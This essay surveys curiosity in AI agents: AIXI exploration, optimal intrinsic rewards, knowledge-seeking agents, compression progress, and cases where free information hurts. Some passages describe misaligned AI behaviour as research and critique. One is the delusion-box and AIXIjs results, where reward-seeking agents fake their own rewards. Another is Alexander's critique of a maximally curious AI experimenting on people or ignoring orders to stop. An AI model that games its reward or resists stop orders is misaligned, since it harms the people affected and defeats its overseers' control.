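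They also have to decide how to value a history that ends, since some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output. The usual reading is that the agent has died and gets nothing more. The alternative is to treat what follows as unknown and assume the worst possible continuation. The choice can determine whether an agent takes a risk. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, while a risky action has an even chance each time of giving 2 or ending the history. If rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the agent gets nothing after the history ends, but 4/3 if what follows is treated as unknown and the worst possible continuation gives 1 per step.

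Wyeth and Hutter prove nothing about how much these agents explore, and they note that guarantees of good performance are hard to prove in such a general setting. However, the dogmatic argument doesn't seem to depend on reward. An agent that wants rare stamps should also be deterred if its prior gives high weight to a world in which any departure from the policy means no more stamps. Knowledge-seeking agents also fit into Wyeth and Hutter's framework, and for them an untested belief is itself a reason to depart from the policy.

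## The view that limited learners need curiosity built in

AIXI can fail to explore even with unlimited computing power. Real learners also have small memories, short lives and faulty models of the world, so they may never realize that exploring would help. Singh, Barto, Sorg and the psychologist Richard Lewis argue that a designer can compensate for such limits by giving the learner a goal that differs from the designer's own.

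### The optimal reward problem

In most reinforcement learning, a single reward function both measures how well the agent does and guides what it learns. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. The designer has an objective *F*, which gives a score to the agent's whole life. The agent learns from a reward function *r*, which may be quite different. The best reward function is the one whose agent scores highest, on average, on the designer's objective:

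*r*\* = argmaxᵣ E[ *F*(*h*) | *A*(*r*), *P* ].

Here *h* is the history of everything the agent *A* observes and does when it learns from *r* in an environment drawn from *P*, the range of environments it might face. The designer searches over a set of candidate reward functions but doesn't change how the agent learns or plans. The objective is always one of the candidates, so the best reward function can't do worse than the objective. Only experiments can show how much better it does, and for which agents.

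The idea came from evolution. For an animal, *F* is reproductive success and *r* is whatever the animal finds rewarding. Evolution selects a good *r* over many lives, and each animal uses it to learn about its environment. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons to think that evolution built curiosity in, rather than animals learning to like exploring because it led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had time to connect exploring with food. A learned liking would also fade once exploring stopped leading to food, but the appeal of exploring lasts without any food.

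### Water, boxes and worms

Singh, Lewis and Barto's first experiment involved hunger and thirst, not curiosity. An agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied from life to life. It scored a point for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking scored nothing, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that beat the best food-only reward penalised thirst. The score peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent drank too much and ate too little.

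Their next experiment produced something like play. The grid now had two boxes, and a closed box contained food. When the agent opened one, it had a single step in which to eat before the food escaped. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The search covered about 54,000 reward functions, and the best one gave these rewards:

| Situation | Reward |
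|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 |

Opening a box therefore slightly increased the agent's reward even when the box was empty. The agent spent the first half of its life learning to run between the boxes and open them, and it ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning when the food appeared.

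Novelty itself was a candidate in a third experiment, which Singh and colleagues published in 2010. A bird searches for worms in three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. It can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and when it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans as far ahead as it needs to, but its model treats its current observation as all that matters, so it can't take into account that it has just searched a corridor and found it empty. The candidate reward functions had the form

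*r* = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/*c*),

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action at once brings no novelty reward, while an action last taken ten steps ago brings 0.9β₂.

The designer's objective counts only worms, but the best reward function for this bird gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. With these weights, the bird ate an average of 409 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 61, and a bird rewarded only for worms ate about one, because its model kept predicting food where it had found some before.

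The researchers included novelty as a candidate because they expected it to help, so the experiment doesn't show that a blind search would have produced it. They also used tiny worlds that they had designed to expose the agents' weaknesses. The results are good evidence that curiosity can help a limited agent, but not of how often it does.

### Why the agent's limits matter

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested whether the benefit comes from the agent's limits. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching and eating a worm can take eight steps of planning. If the bird can plan only three steps ahead and the worm is seven steps away, every action looks equally worthless to it, and it wanders at random. A novelty reward makes it search systematically until the worm comes within range.

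Birds that did no planning moved at random, whatever their reward function. A bird rewarded only for worms was already optimal if it planned eight or more steps ahead. The best reward function helped most at depths in between. At some depths, a bird with that reward function did at least as well as one that was rewarded only for worms but could plan two steps further ahead.

They also tried agents that could plan without limit but had the wrong model. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

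| World | What the model gets wrong | Random | Rewarded for worms only | Best reward function | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | Ignores where the bird has already looked | 6.0 | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | Treats two different squares as one | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Wind | Ignores a fan that blows the bird away from the worm | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

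In the hidden-worm world, the comparison agent remembers which corridors it has searched and plans accordingly. It eats about 50% more worms than the novelty-seeking bird. In the other two worlds, the comparison agent takes the longer route around the difficult squares.

The best reward functions in those two worlds are close to the opposite of curiosity. Their largest term penalises the bird for being in places that its model predicts badly, with a weight of about −0.97, compared with about 0.05 for trying actions it has seldom taken. In the dark room, a bird rewarded only for worms keeps going in and out of the same door, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. The bird can't learn a better model, so the designer does best to choose a reward that keeps it away. Limited learners therefore need a reward suited to their particular limits, and that reward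 need not favour curiosity.

### When the benefit disappears

The 2010 paper conjectured that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a specially designed reward. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), states this outright. Suppose the agent is Bayes-optimal, its prior matches *P*, and its reward is the designer's objective. It then already follows the policy with the highest average score of any policy. Changing its reward could only make it choose another policy, which can't score higher.

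The agent needs the right prior as well as unlimited computation. AIXI with a dogmatic prior plans perfectly, but a large enough bonus for departing from its usual policy could still improve its results. Singh and colleagues quote a similar point about evolution from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible, but an agent without that understanding can do better if it also values eating and sex.

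### Bonuses in place of planning

An agent that plans as though its current beliefs will never change has no reason to explore for the sake of learning. Designers can give it one by adding an exploration bonus to its reward.

In 2009, J. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng proposed giving each action a bonus of β/*n*, where *n* is the number of times the agent has tried it in that state. According to *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, Kolter and Ng proved that with a suitable β this agent comes close to Bayesian planning after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and that it learns nothing about where one action leads by trying another.

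A count can't reflect what the agent knew beforehand, or what one action reveals about another. Sorg, Singh and Lewis therefore base their bonus on the variance of the agent's beliefs. For an unknown reward, the bonus is a constant times the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the action's average reward, and a similar term covers uncertainty about where the action leads. Their argument has three steps:

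1. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the true value is unlikely to be many standard deviations from the agent's estimate.
2. If the bonus equals that many standard deviations, the agent will seldom undervalue an action, so it won't overlook a good one.
3. Each time the agent tries an action that it overvalues, it learns more about it. The standard deviation tends to fall, and the bonus falls with it.

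They prove that a version of this agent acts almost optimally, with high probability, on all but a limited number of steps. If the agent knows that its environment involves no chance, a single try removes an action's bonus.

The first test used a chain of five states. One action moves the agent along the chain, and the agent earns 1 per step once it reaches the end. The other action returns it to the start and earns 0.2 immediately. With probability 0.2, the effects are swapped. A built-in curiosity bonus barely helped an agent that knew everything except this probability, raising its total reward from 3,642 to 3,645. The bonus helped more when the agent had to learn separately where each action led from each state, raising the total from 3,078 to 3,465.

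### Too much exploring, and the pull of noise

A bonus can lead to too much exploring, as in the example with one untried arm and one arm with a known average reward of 0.6. Under a uniform prior, the agent expects a reward of 0.5 from the untried arm, with a standard deviation of 0.289. If the bonus equals one standard deviation, the untried arm scores 0.5 + 0.289 = 0.789, so the agent tries it. After one failure, that arm's score falls to 0.569 and the agent returns to the known arm, as the optimal plan for four pulls does. But the agent would also try the untried arm if it had only one pull left and could never use what it learned.

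The weight that guarantees good results is much larger. Under the formula of Sorg and colleagues, it must be about 9 to give a 90 per cent probability that the agent undervalues neither arm. The agent then leaves the unknown arm only after 14 failures in a row, although before the fourteenth pull it already believes the arm has only about a 3 in a million chance of being better than the known one. The guarantee is for a learner that might face very unfavourable cases, and in ordinary cases such a large weight can waste a great deal of reward. Where exploring can be fatal, as in the game Hunt the Wumpus, one of the test worlds Sorg and colleagues used, the loss may be permanent.

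An agent rewarded for surprise may watch noise forever, like the agent that preferred a display of random digits to inspecting an alarm. If it watches someone toss a fair coin, it can never predict the next toss, so each toss brings one bit of surprise. The variance bonus avoids this problem because it depends on the agent's uncertainty about the coin's bias. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the standard deviation of the agent's beliefs about the bias has fallen from 0.289 to 0.049, and it keeps falling with more tosses.

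Every action becomes novel again if the bird neglects it for long enough, so the bird's novelty reward doesn't fade. The bird needs this because the worms keep moving. If nothing changed, the bird would still go on checking places it already knew.

### Finding the reward automatically

The early experiments tested nearly every reward function in a small set of candidates, which quickly becomes impractical as the set grows. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that adjusts the reward function in small steps during the agent's life to better meet the designer's objective. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2018) builds on the same framework and also says a separate reward is useful because of limits on the agent's computation, its data and the way it represents the world.

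*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes simulated agents that inherit a reward function from a parent, learn from it during their lives, and reproduce or die according to their age and energy. No central program selects which agents reproduce. The rewards that evolve concern food and movement, so the simulation doesn't test whether curiosity would evolve in the same way.

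### Can a learner become capable without the drive?

Some people make the stronger claim that designers can't train a highly capable learner in a complex environment without giving it a curiosity drive. They point out that animals far simpler than humans seem to have one. Evolution in effect searched over reward functions as well as brains, and it kept curiosity. They also point out that researchers have added curiosity rewards to programs learning video games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

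The claim that limited learners need built-in curiosity is about training, so a designer might still be able to remove the drive later, once the agent understands that information is useful. For example, people often read tedious manuals to get something done, even when they are more curious about something else.

One objection is that an agent without built-in curiosity would stop noticing when circumstances changed. But DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess extremely well without a built-in desire to protect its queen, even though the queen is so important. It learned what a queen is worth from the games it won and lost, and it can give the queen up when that helps it win. A capable agent could learn when to look for information in the same way, or calculate when to do so if the calculation is feasible.

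Sorg argues that winning and losing at chess give a learner very little feedback, so it might help to reward the learner for capturing the opponent's queen as well. AlphaZero succeeded without such a reward, but a weaker learner may still benefit from one.

The analogy is also weak because a program that carelessly loses its queen tends to lose the game, and so learns from the mistake, while a learner that doesn't explore may never see what it has missed, like the greedy learner that stays with the worse arm forever. In the world of empty boxes, an agent that learns only from eating gets no useful feedback for half its life. So the chess example is better evidence that an already capable agent could do without a curiosity drive than that a learner could become capable without one.

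### Whose end, and whose means?

Curiosity is a terminal goal for the bird, whose reward function directly rewards neglected actions whether or not they lead to a worm. It is instrumental for the designer, who chose that reward function only because it leads to more worms. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Even sex only predicts evolutionary success, and childhood play predicts it less directly.

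The best reward function for an agent can conflict with its designer's preferences. In an experiment in Sorg's thesis, the designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. The agent can catch a fish only by carrying a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. An agent that lives for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. The best reward function for that lifespan strongly rewards eating worms and penalises eating fish, which reverses the designer's preference. For lifespans of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function strongly favours fish.

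An agent built for the shorter life but left running for longer would keep eating worms, because its own goal would give it no reason to change. A curiosity drive carries the same risk. If the designer gave the bird perfect memory and unlimited planning but left its reward function alone, the bird would still value novelty far more than worms, even though a reward for worms alone would then serve the designer at least as well.

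## The view that knowledge is a goal in itself

The designer of the worm-eating bird gave it a taste for novelty so that it would get more worms. *Universal Knowledge-SeekingAgents* (Orseau, 2011) instead describes an agent that gets no reward from outside and whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Orseau objected that AIXI isn't fully autonomous, because it needs a teacher to hand out its rewards. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) then gave the agent a better definition of knowledge.

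### Learning and noise

The 2013 agent learns and plans as AIXI does, and only its utility is different. For an observation *e*, it is the fall in the agent's uncertainty:

*u*(*e*) = Ent(beliefs before *e*) − Ent(beliefs after *e*).

Ent stands for entropy, Σ *w*(ν) log₂(1/*w*(ν)), where *w*(ν) is the agent's probability for environment ν. Two equally likely environments give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. A single observation can increase entropy, for example when it counts against a hypothesis the agent was nearly sure of. But entropy never increases on average over all possible observations, and its average decrease equals the average information gain measured by KL divergence.

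*AIXIjs* derives a useful form of that average, Σ *w*(ν) KL(ν‖ξ), where ξ is the agent's overall forecast, the average of its hypotheses' forecasts weighted by *w*(ν). The more the hypotheses disagree about what will follow an action, the more information the agent can expect to gain from it.

The 2011 agent was paid for surprise instead. In one version its utility was log₂(1/ξ(*e*)), which is large when it had thought the observation improbable. The average of this quantity has two parts:

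average surprise = expected information gain + average noise.

Noise here means the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. Suppose an agent thinks a machine is equally likely to be wired in either of two ways. It can test the machine, or it can watch a screen that shows one of eight colours at random. The table gives the results in bits.

| Action | Average surprise | Noise | Expected information gain |
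|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the screen | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Test that is always right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test that is right 80% of the time | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Perfect test, repeated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The surprise-seeking agent watches the screen forever because it gets 3 bits of surprise at each step. The information-seeking agent runs the perfect test once and then has nothing more to learn from the machine or the screen. If it had only the 80 per cent test, it would expect to gain 0.28 bits from the first trial and 0.18 from the second. It could never expect to gain more than 1 bit in total, because it began with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

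In a world without chance, the noise term is zero, so rewarding surprise rewards learning and the 2011 agent works as intended. But Orseau conceded in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

The experiments in *AIXIjs* support this. In a ten-by-ten maze with a source of noise, the surprise-seekers stopped exploring, while the information-seeker explored as normal. In another run, the information-seeker reached the maze's reward dispenser at step 72 and kept exploring. At step 200, long after it had visited every reachable square, it still had a little to learn about those squares. These worlds are tiny, and the programs only approximate the ideal agents, but they show the fault that the formula predicts.

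Practical learners usually can't compute information gain exactly. In *Knowledge and surprise*, a lecture on curiosity in animals and machines, Nagel (2023) describes a remedy that takes less computation, in which the learner predicts lasting features of its environment instead of raw sensations. Less of its surprise then comes from flicker and static.

### What the agent is guaranteed to learn

AIXI can stop exploring too early because a satisfactory reward can go on forever. A knowledge-seeking agent with finite initial uncertainty can expect to gain only a finite number of bits in total, so it eventually learns almost nothing from whatever it keeps doing. If its hypotheses still disagree about an action it has never taken, that action is by then its best source of information, and the agent takes it.

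The dogmatic prior fails for the same reason. In the earlier example, AIXI gave a probability of 0.99 to a world that would punish any departure from a fixed policy. A knowledge-seeking agent can find out whether it is in that world by departing from the policy, and it expects to gain about 0.08 bits of information by doing so. It departs once it expects to learn less than that from following the policy.

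Orseau and his colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI in general does not. The agent is also asymptotically optimal by its own standard, meaning that the information it can expect to gain approaches the most that any policy could still obtain, but sources differ on how widely this holds. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the result for deterministic computable environments, while *AIXIjs* extends it to environments that involve chance. The theorem about predictions is more informative, since an agent with nothing left to learn is trivially optimal.

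Even so, the agent never becomes certain of everything. *AIXIjs* gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Nothing the agent sees before Tuesday can refute it, and similar hypotheses about later dates will remain after Tuesday has passed. The agent can learn to predict well without ever ruling them all out.

The knowledge-seeking agent also doesn't value accurate predictions for their own sake. An agent that did might jump into a trap where every observation is the same whatever it does, because it could then predict perfectly. Orseau points out in the interview that the knowledge-seeking agent places no value on such a trap, because it would learn nothing there.

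The knowledge-seeking agent also resists a more familiar kind of cheating. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), offered four kinds of agent a "delusion box", which let them control their own observations. The box undermined the agents that sought reward, a set goal or correct predictions, but the knowledge-seeker behaved as intended. Orseau's explanation is that an agent can use the box to fake rewards but can't learn anything from it, because it already knows whatever it would put in. He suspected, but wasn't sure, that no other worthwhile goal has this property. AIXI has no such protection. In one *AIXIjs* demonstration, a reward-seeking agent was looking for the dispenser when it came within planning range of a square that would make all its later observations maximally rewarding. It went straight to the square and stopped doing anything useful.

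### One line of code

Knowledge is thus a coherent goal, and an agent can pursue it as methodically as any other. No computer can run the ideal version, but Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker by making successive guesses that eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have. *QKSA* (Sarkar, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to an agent that explores a quantum environment, replacing the KL divergence with measures of distance between quantum states.

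None of this means that intelligent agents come to value knowledge as a goal in itself. In *AIXIjs*, the programmer turns a reward-seeking Bayesian agent into a knowledge-seeking one by replacing its utility function. The agents learn and plan in the same way, and some differ by a single line of code. The knowledge-seeker values knowledge because a programmer gave it that goal, and the theorems about it don't address whether an agent with another goal would ever adopt this one.

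### Progress in compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber's version of the goal is meant for learners with limited computing power. A learner stores its observations, and it can store them in fewer bits if it finds regularities in them. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, proposes rewarding it for actions that lead to better compression. In symbols,

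*r* = C(*h*, old compressor) − C(*h*, new compressor),

where C(*h*, *p*) is the number of bits the learner needs to store its history *h* with compressor *p*. Suppose a sequence of 1,000 bits consists of a hidden ten-bit pattern, repeated. Before the learner notices, it needs about 1,000 bits to store the sequence. Afterwards it might need 30, so the discovery earns 970. Looking at the sequence again earns nothing. A thousand random bits earn nothing at any time, because there is no pattern to find, and a dark room soon earns nothing because the learner masters it at once.

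Unlike information gain, this reward doesn't require new observations. A mathematician makes progress when she finds a short proof, or a pattern in a table of numbers she has had for years. An ideal Bayesian agent has already drawn every conclusion from its data, so it could gain nothing by thinking about the data further.

Schmidhuber (2008) argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* that a drive to get better at compressing data motivates infants, pure mathematicians, composers, dancers and comedians as well as machines. This drive needs no external task. On his account, data are beautiful to an observer who can compress them well, and interesting while the observer is getting better at compressing them.

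Some psychological findings fit the theory that compression progress is rewarding. People report the most curiosity about trivia questions when they are moderately confident of the answer, and infants look longest at moderately unpredictable events. The infant result is better evidence, because an agent rewarded for surprise alone would prefer the least predictable events, whereas one rewarded for progress should prefer events it can learn from. The trivia result doesn't distinguish between the theories, because the answer to a yes-or-no question also carries the most information when the odds are even. A joke may well bring some compression progress, but that doesn't show that people laugh because of it.

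### Reasons to make knowledge the end

One argument is that nobody can foresee what knowledge will be good for. Octopuses touch clams more when they are hungry, but they explore plastic toys just as eagerly whether they are hungry or full. Nagel argues that such play supplies skills before there is any use for them. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb, jump and use ropes to reach a key before scoring, and by one estimate random play reaches the key once in 500,000 attempts. A learner that enjoys finding out what the ropes do may have the skills by the time it needs them.

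This is a good reason to give a learner curiosity, but it still depends on the skills being useful later. An agent with enough foresight could estimate how likely knowledge is to have uses it can't yet name, and value the knowledge accordingly. So the argument supports terminal curiosity mainly as a design for limited learners, which was Singh and Barto's view.

A second argument starts from the possibility that our goals are mistaken. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the entrepreneur Elon Musk said that the most important questions are probably ones we don't yet know to ask. If so, any goal we fix now may rest on false beliefs about the world, and it seems wiser to learn more before choosing one. For example, people once saw nothing wrong with slavery, and a machine built then to serve their values permanently would have preserved that error. But someone who learns in order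 to find a better goal treats knowledge as a means to that goal, so the argument gives a strong reason to investigate before choosing a goal and a weaker reason to want nothing except investigation.

The third argument depends most on knowledge being an end in itself. A learner with no task and no teacher has nothing for its knowledge to serve, so it needs a goal of its own to do anything at all. *AIXIjs* adds that knowledge is less arbitrary than other goals, since it is an objective quantity once the designer has chosen the hypotheses and the prior. But that is a large condition, because two agents with different priors would disagree about which experiments were worth doing.

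### The proposal for a maximally curious AI

Musk has proposed this goal as a way to make AI safe. When he launched xAI in 2023, Dezeen reported that the aim stated on its website was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Musk reasoned that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity (Fortune, 2023). He preferred this approach to programming morality into a machine, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

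He still held the view in 2026. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* quotes him as saying his "intuition suggests that maximally curious AI is the safest AI". *xAI's Mission*, a summary of a clip from his interview that year with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, shortens the company's mission to understanding the universe and links it to carrying humanity into the future.

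This view has some merit, because an agent that seeks information has a reason not to destroy what it hasn't yet studied, since some of that information would be lost for good. The blogger Scott Alexander sympathises with the aim, but argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that xAI's plan would fail, and would be dangerous if it succeeded. He notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies are usually harmed as a result. An AI that cared only about knowledge might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, and make half of humanity happy and the other half suffer, with one half as the control group. Kindness would be a separate value, and a maximally curious agent would choose an experiment over kindness whenever the two conflicted.

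Alexander also expects such an AI to lose interest in flourishing people once it has learned what it wanted to know about them, perhaps after scanning them and running low-compute simulations in their place. The mathematics of information gain supports him, because the agent's utility comes from what it doesn't yet know, and each discovery leaves less to learn. Musk's comparison with asteroids doesn't answer this objection, because a superintelligence wouldn't have to choose between people and bare rock. It could also take the Earth apart and build a particle accelerator.

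Specifying what the AI should be curious about is also hard. Alexander imagines one that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and empties the solar system to make this easier. He imagines another that measures interest by complexity and replaces people with random noise. The 2013 knowledge-seeking agent was designed to avoid the second mistake, and it avoids much of the first because it doesn't value predictability for its own sake. But information gain counts every bit equally, while people find some facts more interesting than others. A child may love facts about dinosaurs and be bored by history homework, and most people care more about their neighbours' quarrels than about the chemistry of carbon. An AI without those preferences might find fingerprints the most intricate thing about us, and Alexander imagines it growing a trillion fingers in vats. To specify human-like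 curiosity, designers would have to capture much of what humans value, which is the problem Musk hoped to avoid.

Even with a perfect definition of curiosity, designers would need a way to make it an AI's goal. They train current systems by rewarding behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same curious-looking behaviour in training. Alexander would therefore rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be as curious as possible and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, an order that an AI whose own goal was to learn would have no reason to obey.

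## When free information is worthless or harmful

Good's theorem shows that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, given certain assumptions about the information, the agent's beliefs and how it chooses. This gives an agent with nearly any goal a reason to gather free information, even if it doesn't value knowledge for itself. But philosophers, statisticians and economists have found cases where one of these assumptions fails and a sensible agent would refuse free information, or even pay to avoid it.

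### Spoilers, and being seen to look

A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because she enjoys suspense. A plot summary would reveal the villain and make her prefer the biography, so she avoids it. The case appears in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. Good's proof assumes that an act is worth the same in a given state of the world whether or not the agent has obtained the information, but knowing the villain makes the novel worth less to this reader. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, reply that such information isn't free, because the lost suspense is a cost, and so the theorem stands.

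Other people can also make free information harmful. Suppose a painting is equally likely to be genuine or a copy. The owner values a genuine painting at 100 and a copy at 0, and a buyer values either at 20 more. They always settle on a price halfway between their valuations. If neither knows whether the painting is genuine, the price is 60. The table shows what happens if the owner can have it examined for free.

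| What the owner does | What follows | Her average gain from trade |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | Sells at 60 | 10 |
| Looks in secret | Keeps a genuine painting, sells a copy at 60 | 30 |
| Looks, and the buyer knows | Keeps a genuine painting, sells a copy at 10 | 5 |

If the buyer knows that the owner has examined the painting, he realises that she would sell a genuine one only for 100 or more. He can't safely offer that much, because she would accept it for a copy as well. So she would pay up to 5 to prove that she hadn't looked. She loses only because the buyer responds to her looking. If his offer stayed at 60, the examination would still be worth 20 to her, as Good's theorem leads us to expect.

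Information can also hurt when everyone gets it. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that news can prevent people from insuring against a risk. Suppose rain will fall on just one of two farms, with equal probability, and the farmer who gets it will earn 100 while the other earns nothing. If each farmer's utility is the square root of income, an agreement to split the money equally gives each a utility of about 7.1. If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the lucky farmer won't agree, so each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is only 5. Both would vote to delay the forecast until they had signed, although each would like to see it early if the other couldn't.

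### When looking is itself a clue

In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent must choose between a black box and a white one, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. The weather doesn't affect what is in the boxes, but a reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to look, or $2 in the white box if she didn't. The agent thinks both predictions equally likely, so without looking it takes the white box, worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will conclude that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which is worth 50 cents on average by the beliefs it had before looking.

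Looking doesn't affect the money, which is already in the boxes, but it does give the agent evidence about the prediction as well as the weather. Whether the agent sees rain or sun, its confidence that the predictor expected it to look rises from 50 per cent to near certainty. Good's proof requires an agent's possible future beliefs to average out to its current ones, which can't happen here because both outcomes raise its confidence.

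Choosing without first looking at the evidence can also be informative. Suppose a psychologist has put $1 in whichever box she thinks the agent would pick with no evidence, and the agent trusts her to be right. An observer offers a note naming the box, and the agent thinks the note is 90 per cent likely to be correct. The agent can expect $1 from picking without the note, but only 90 cents on average from following it. The proof doesn't cover this case because it calculates the value of each box using probabilities that don't depend on which box the agent takes.

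A third case uses Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or take a visible $1,000 as well. A predictor has put $1 million in the box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000. An agent that follows evidential decision theory values an act by what the act is evidence for, so it takes only the closed box. If it could look inside first, it would take the extra $1,000 whatever it saw, and a predictor who foresaw this would have left the box empty. The agent therefore refuses to look. An agent that follows causal decision theory values an act by what the act would bring about, so it takes both anyway and loses nothing by looking.

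Pettigrew reports a theorem by Michael Nielsen (2024) that generalizes this difference. Nielsen considers theories that value an act by supposing that the agent performs it. Under such a theory, free information never has negative value if and only if the agent learns by Bayes' rule and the supposition works by "imaging", which moves the probability of each possible world to the worlds that would result from the act. Some causal theories use imaging, but evidential decision theory doesn't. The theorem doesn't account for evidence provided by the act of looking itself, so the window case can still be a problem for a causal agent.

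### A clock without numbers

The agents so far could at least tell what they had seen. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe one who can't, using an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has a single hand with 60 possible positions. Someone who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

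Before looking, she can buy either of two bets for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the position is odd and the other pays $1 if it is even. Each is worth 50 cents to her, so she should refuse both. Suppose she looks first, and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, so the bet on even now seems worth 67 cents. She buys it and loses 60 cents. If the hand is at an even position, she buys the bet on odd and also loses 60 cents. She can work this out beforehand, so she shouldn't look.

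She can't work out the position from what she has learned. Only a hand at 53 would leave exactly 52, 53 and 54 open, but she can't tell that those are exactly the positions her evidence leaves open. For all she knows, the hand is at 52 and her evidence is "51, 52 or 53". Good's proof requires mutually exclusive results, and hers overlap.

One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow don't claim to settle this, and argue only that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on it. Another objection is that a glance would make her most confident of the middle position, and if she gave it 80 per cent, she would choose the right bet. The example works only if her confidence in the two neighbouring positions adds up to more than 50 per cent, with the price of the bets adjusted to suit. Those levels of confidence would be reasonable for someone whose guesses are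 right one time in three and never out by more than one position.

The case is contrived because the bets depend on the one feature of the clock that the agent gets wrong at a glance. Pettigrew notes that looking is worthwhile when the bet is about which half of the dial the hand is in. So an agent with blurred senses should usually look, but it has to consider what the decision depends on.

Overlapping evidence is sometimes harmless. Suppose someone who is awake can tell that she is awake, while a dreamer can't tell whether she is awake or dreaming. The two possible pieces of evidence overlap, but one implies the other. A theorem that John Geanakoplos proved in 1989 covers this case. It shows that free information never has negative expected value if evidence is always true, one of any two overlapping pieces implies the other, and anyone who learns something also knows that she has learned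 it.

### Agents who expect to misread what they learn

Geanakoplos also studied agents who process good evidence badly, for example by forgetting some of it, thinking wishfully or taking it at face value. In an example of Pettigrew's, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A listener who takes this at face value can then accept a gamble that gains 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise.

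A listener who takes the statement at face value thinks teal has a probability of 1/2 whichever statement he hears. He therefore always accepts the gamble and loses 1/3 on average, so he would do better not to ask, even though asking is free. A listener who knows how the owner chooses her words realises that "teal or ochre" means ochre. He gambles only after "rose or teal" and gains 1/3 on average.

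Miriam Schoenfield proposed a general repair in which one updates on the fact of having received a piece of evidence instead of on the evidence itself. This works for the handkerchief case. The clock-watcher would also learn exactly where the hand is if she followed this rule, but philosophers dispute whether she could, since she doesn't know which evidence she has.

Some agents can't correct how they interpret new information. In 2021, Kevin Dorst and colleagues found exactly how much such an agent must trust its later beliefs for free information never to harm it in any decision. The condition applies to any quantity, such as next month's rainfall, and any threshold, such as 5 millimetres. If the agent learned only that its later self would expect at least 5 millimetres, it should then expect at least 5 millimetres too. The clock-watcher fails this test because, if she learned that her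 later self would favour "even", she should conclude that the position is odd.

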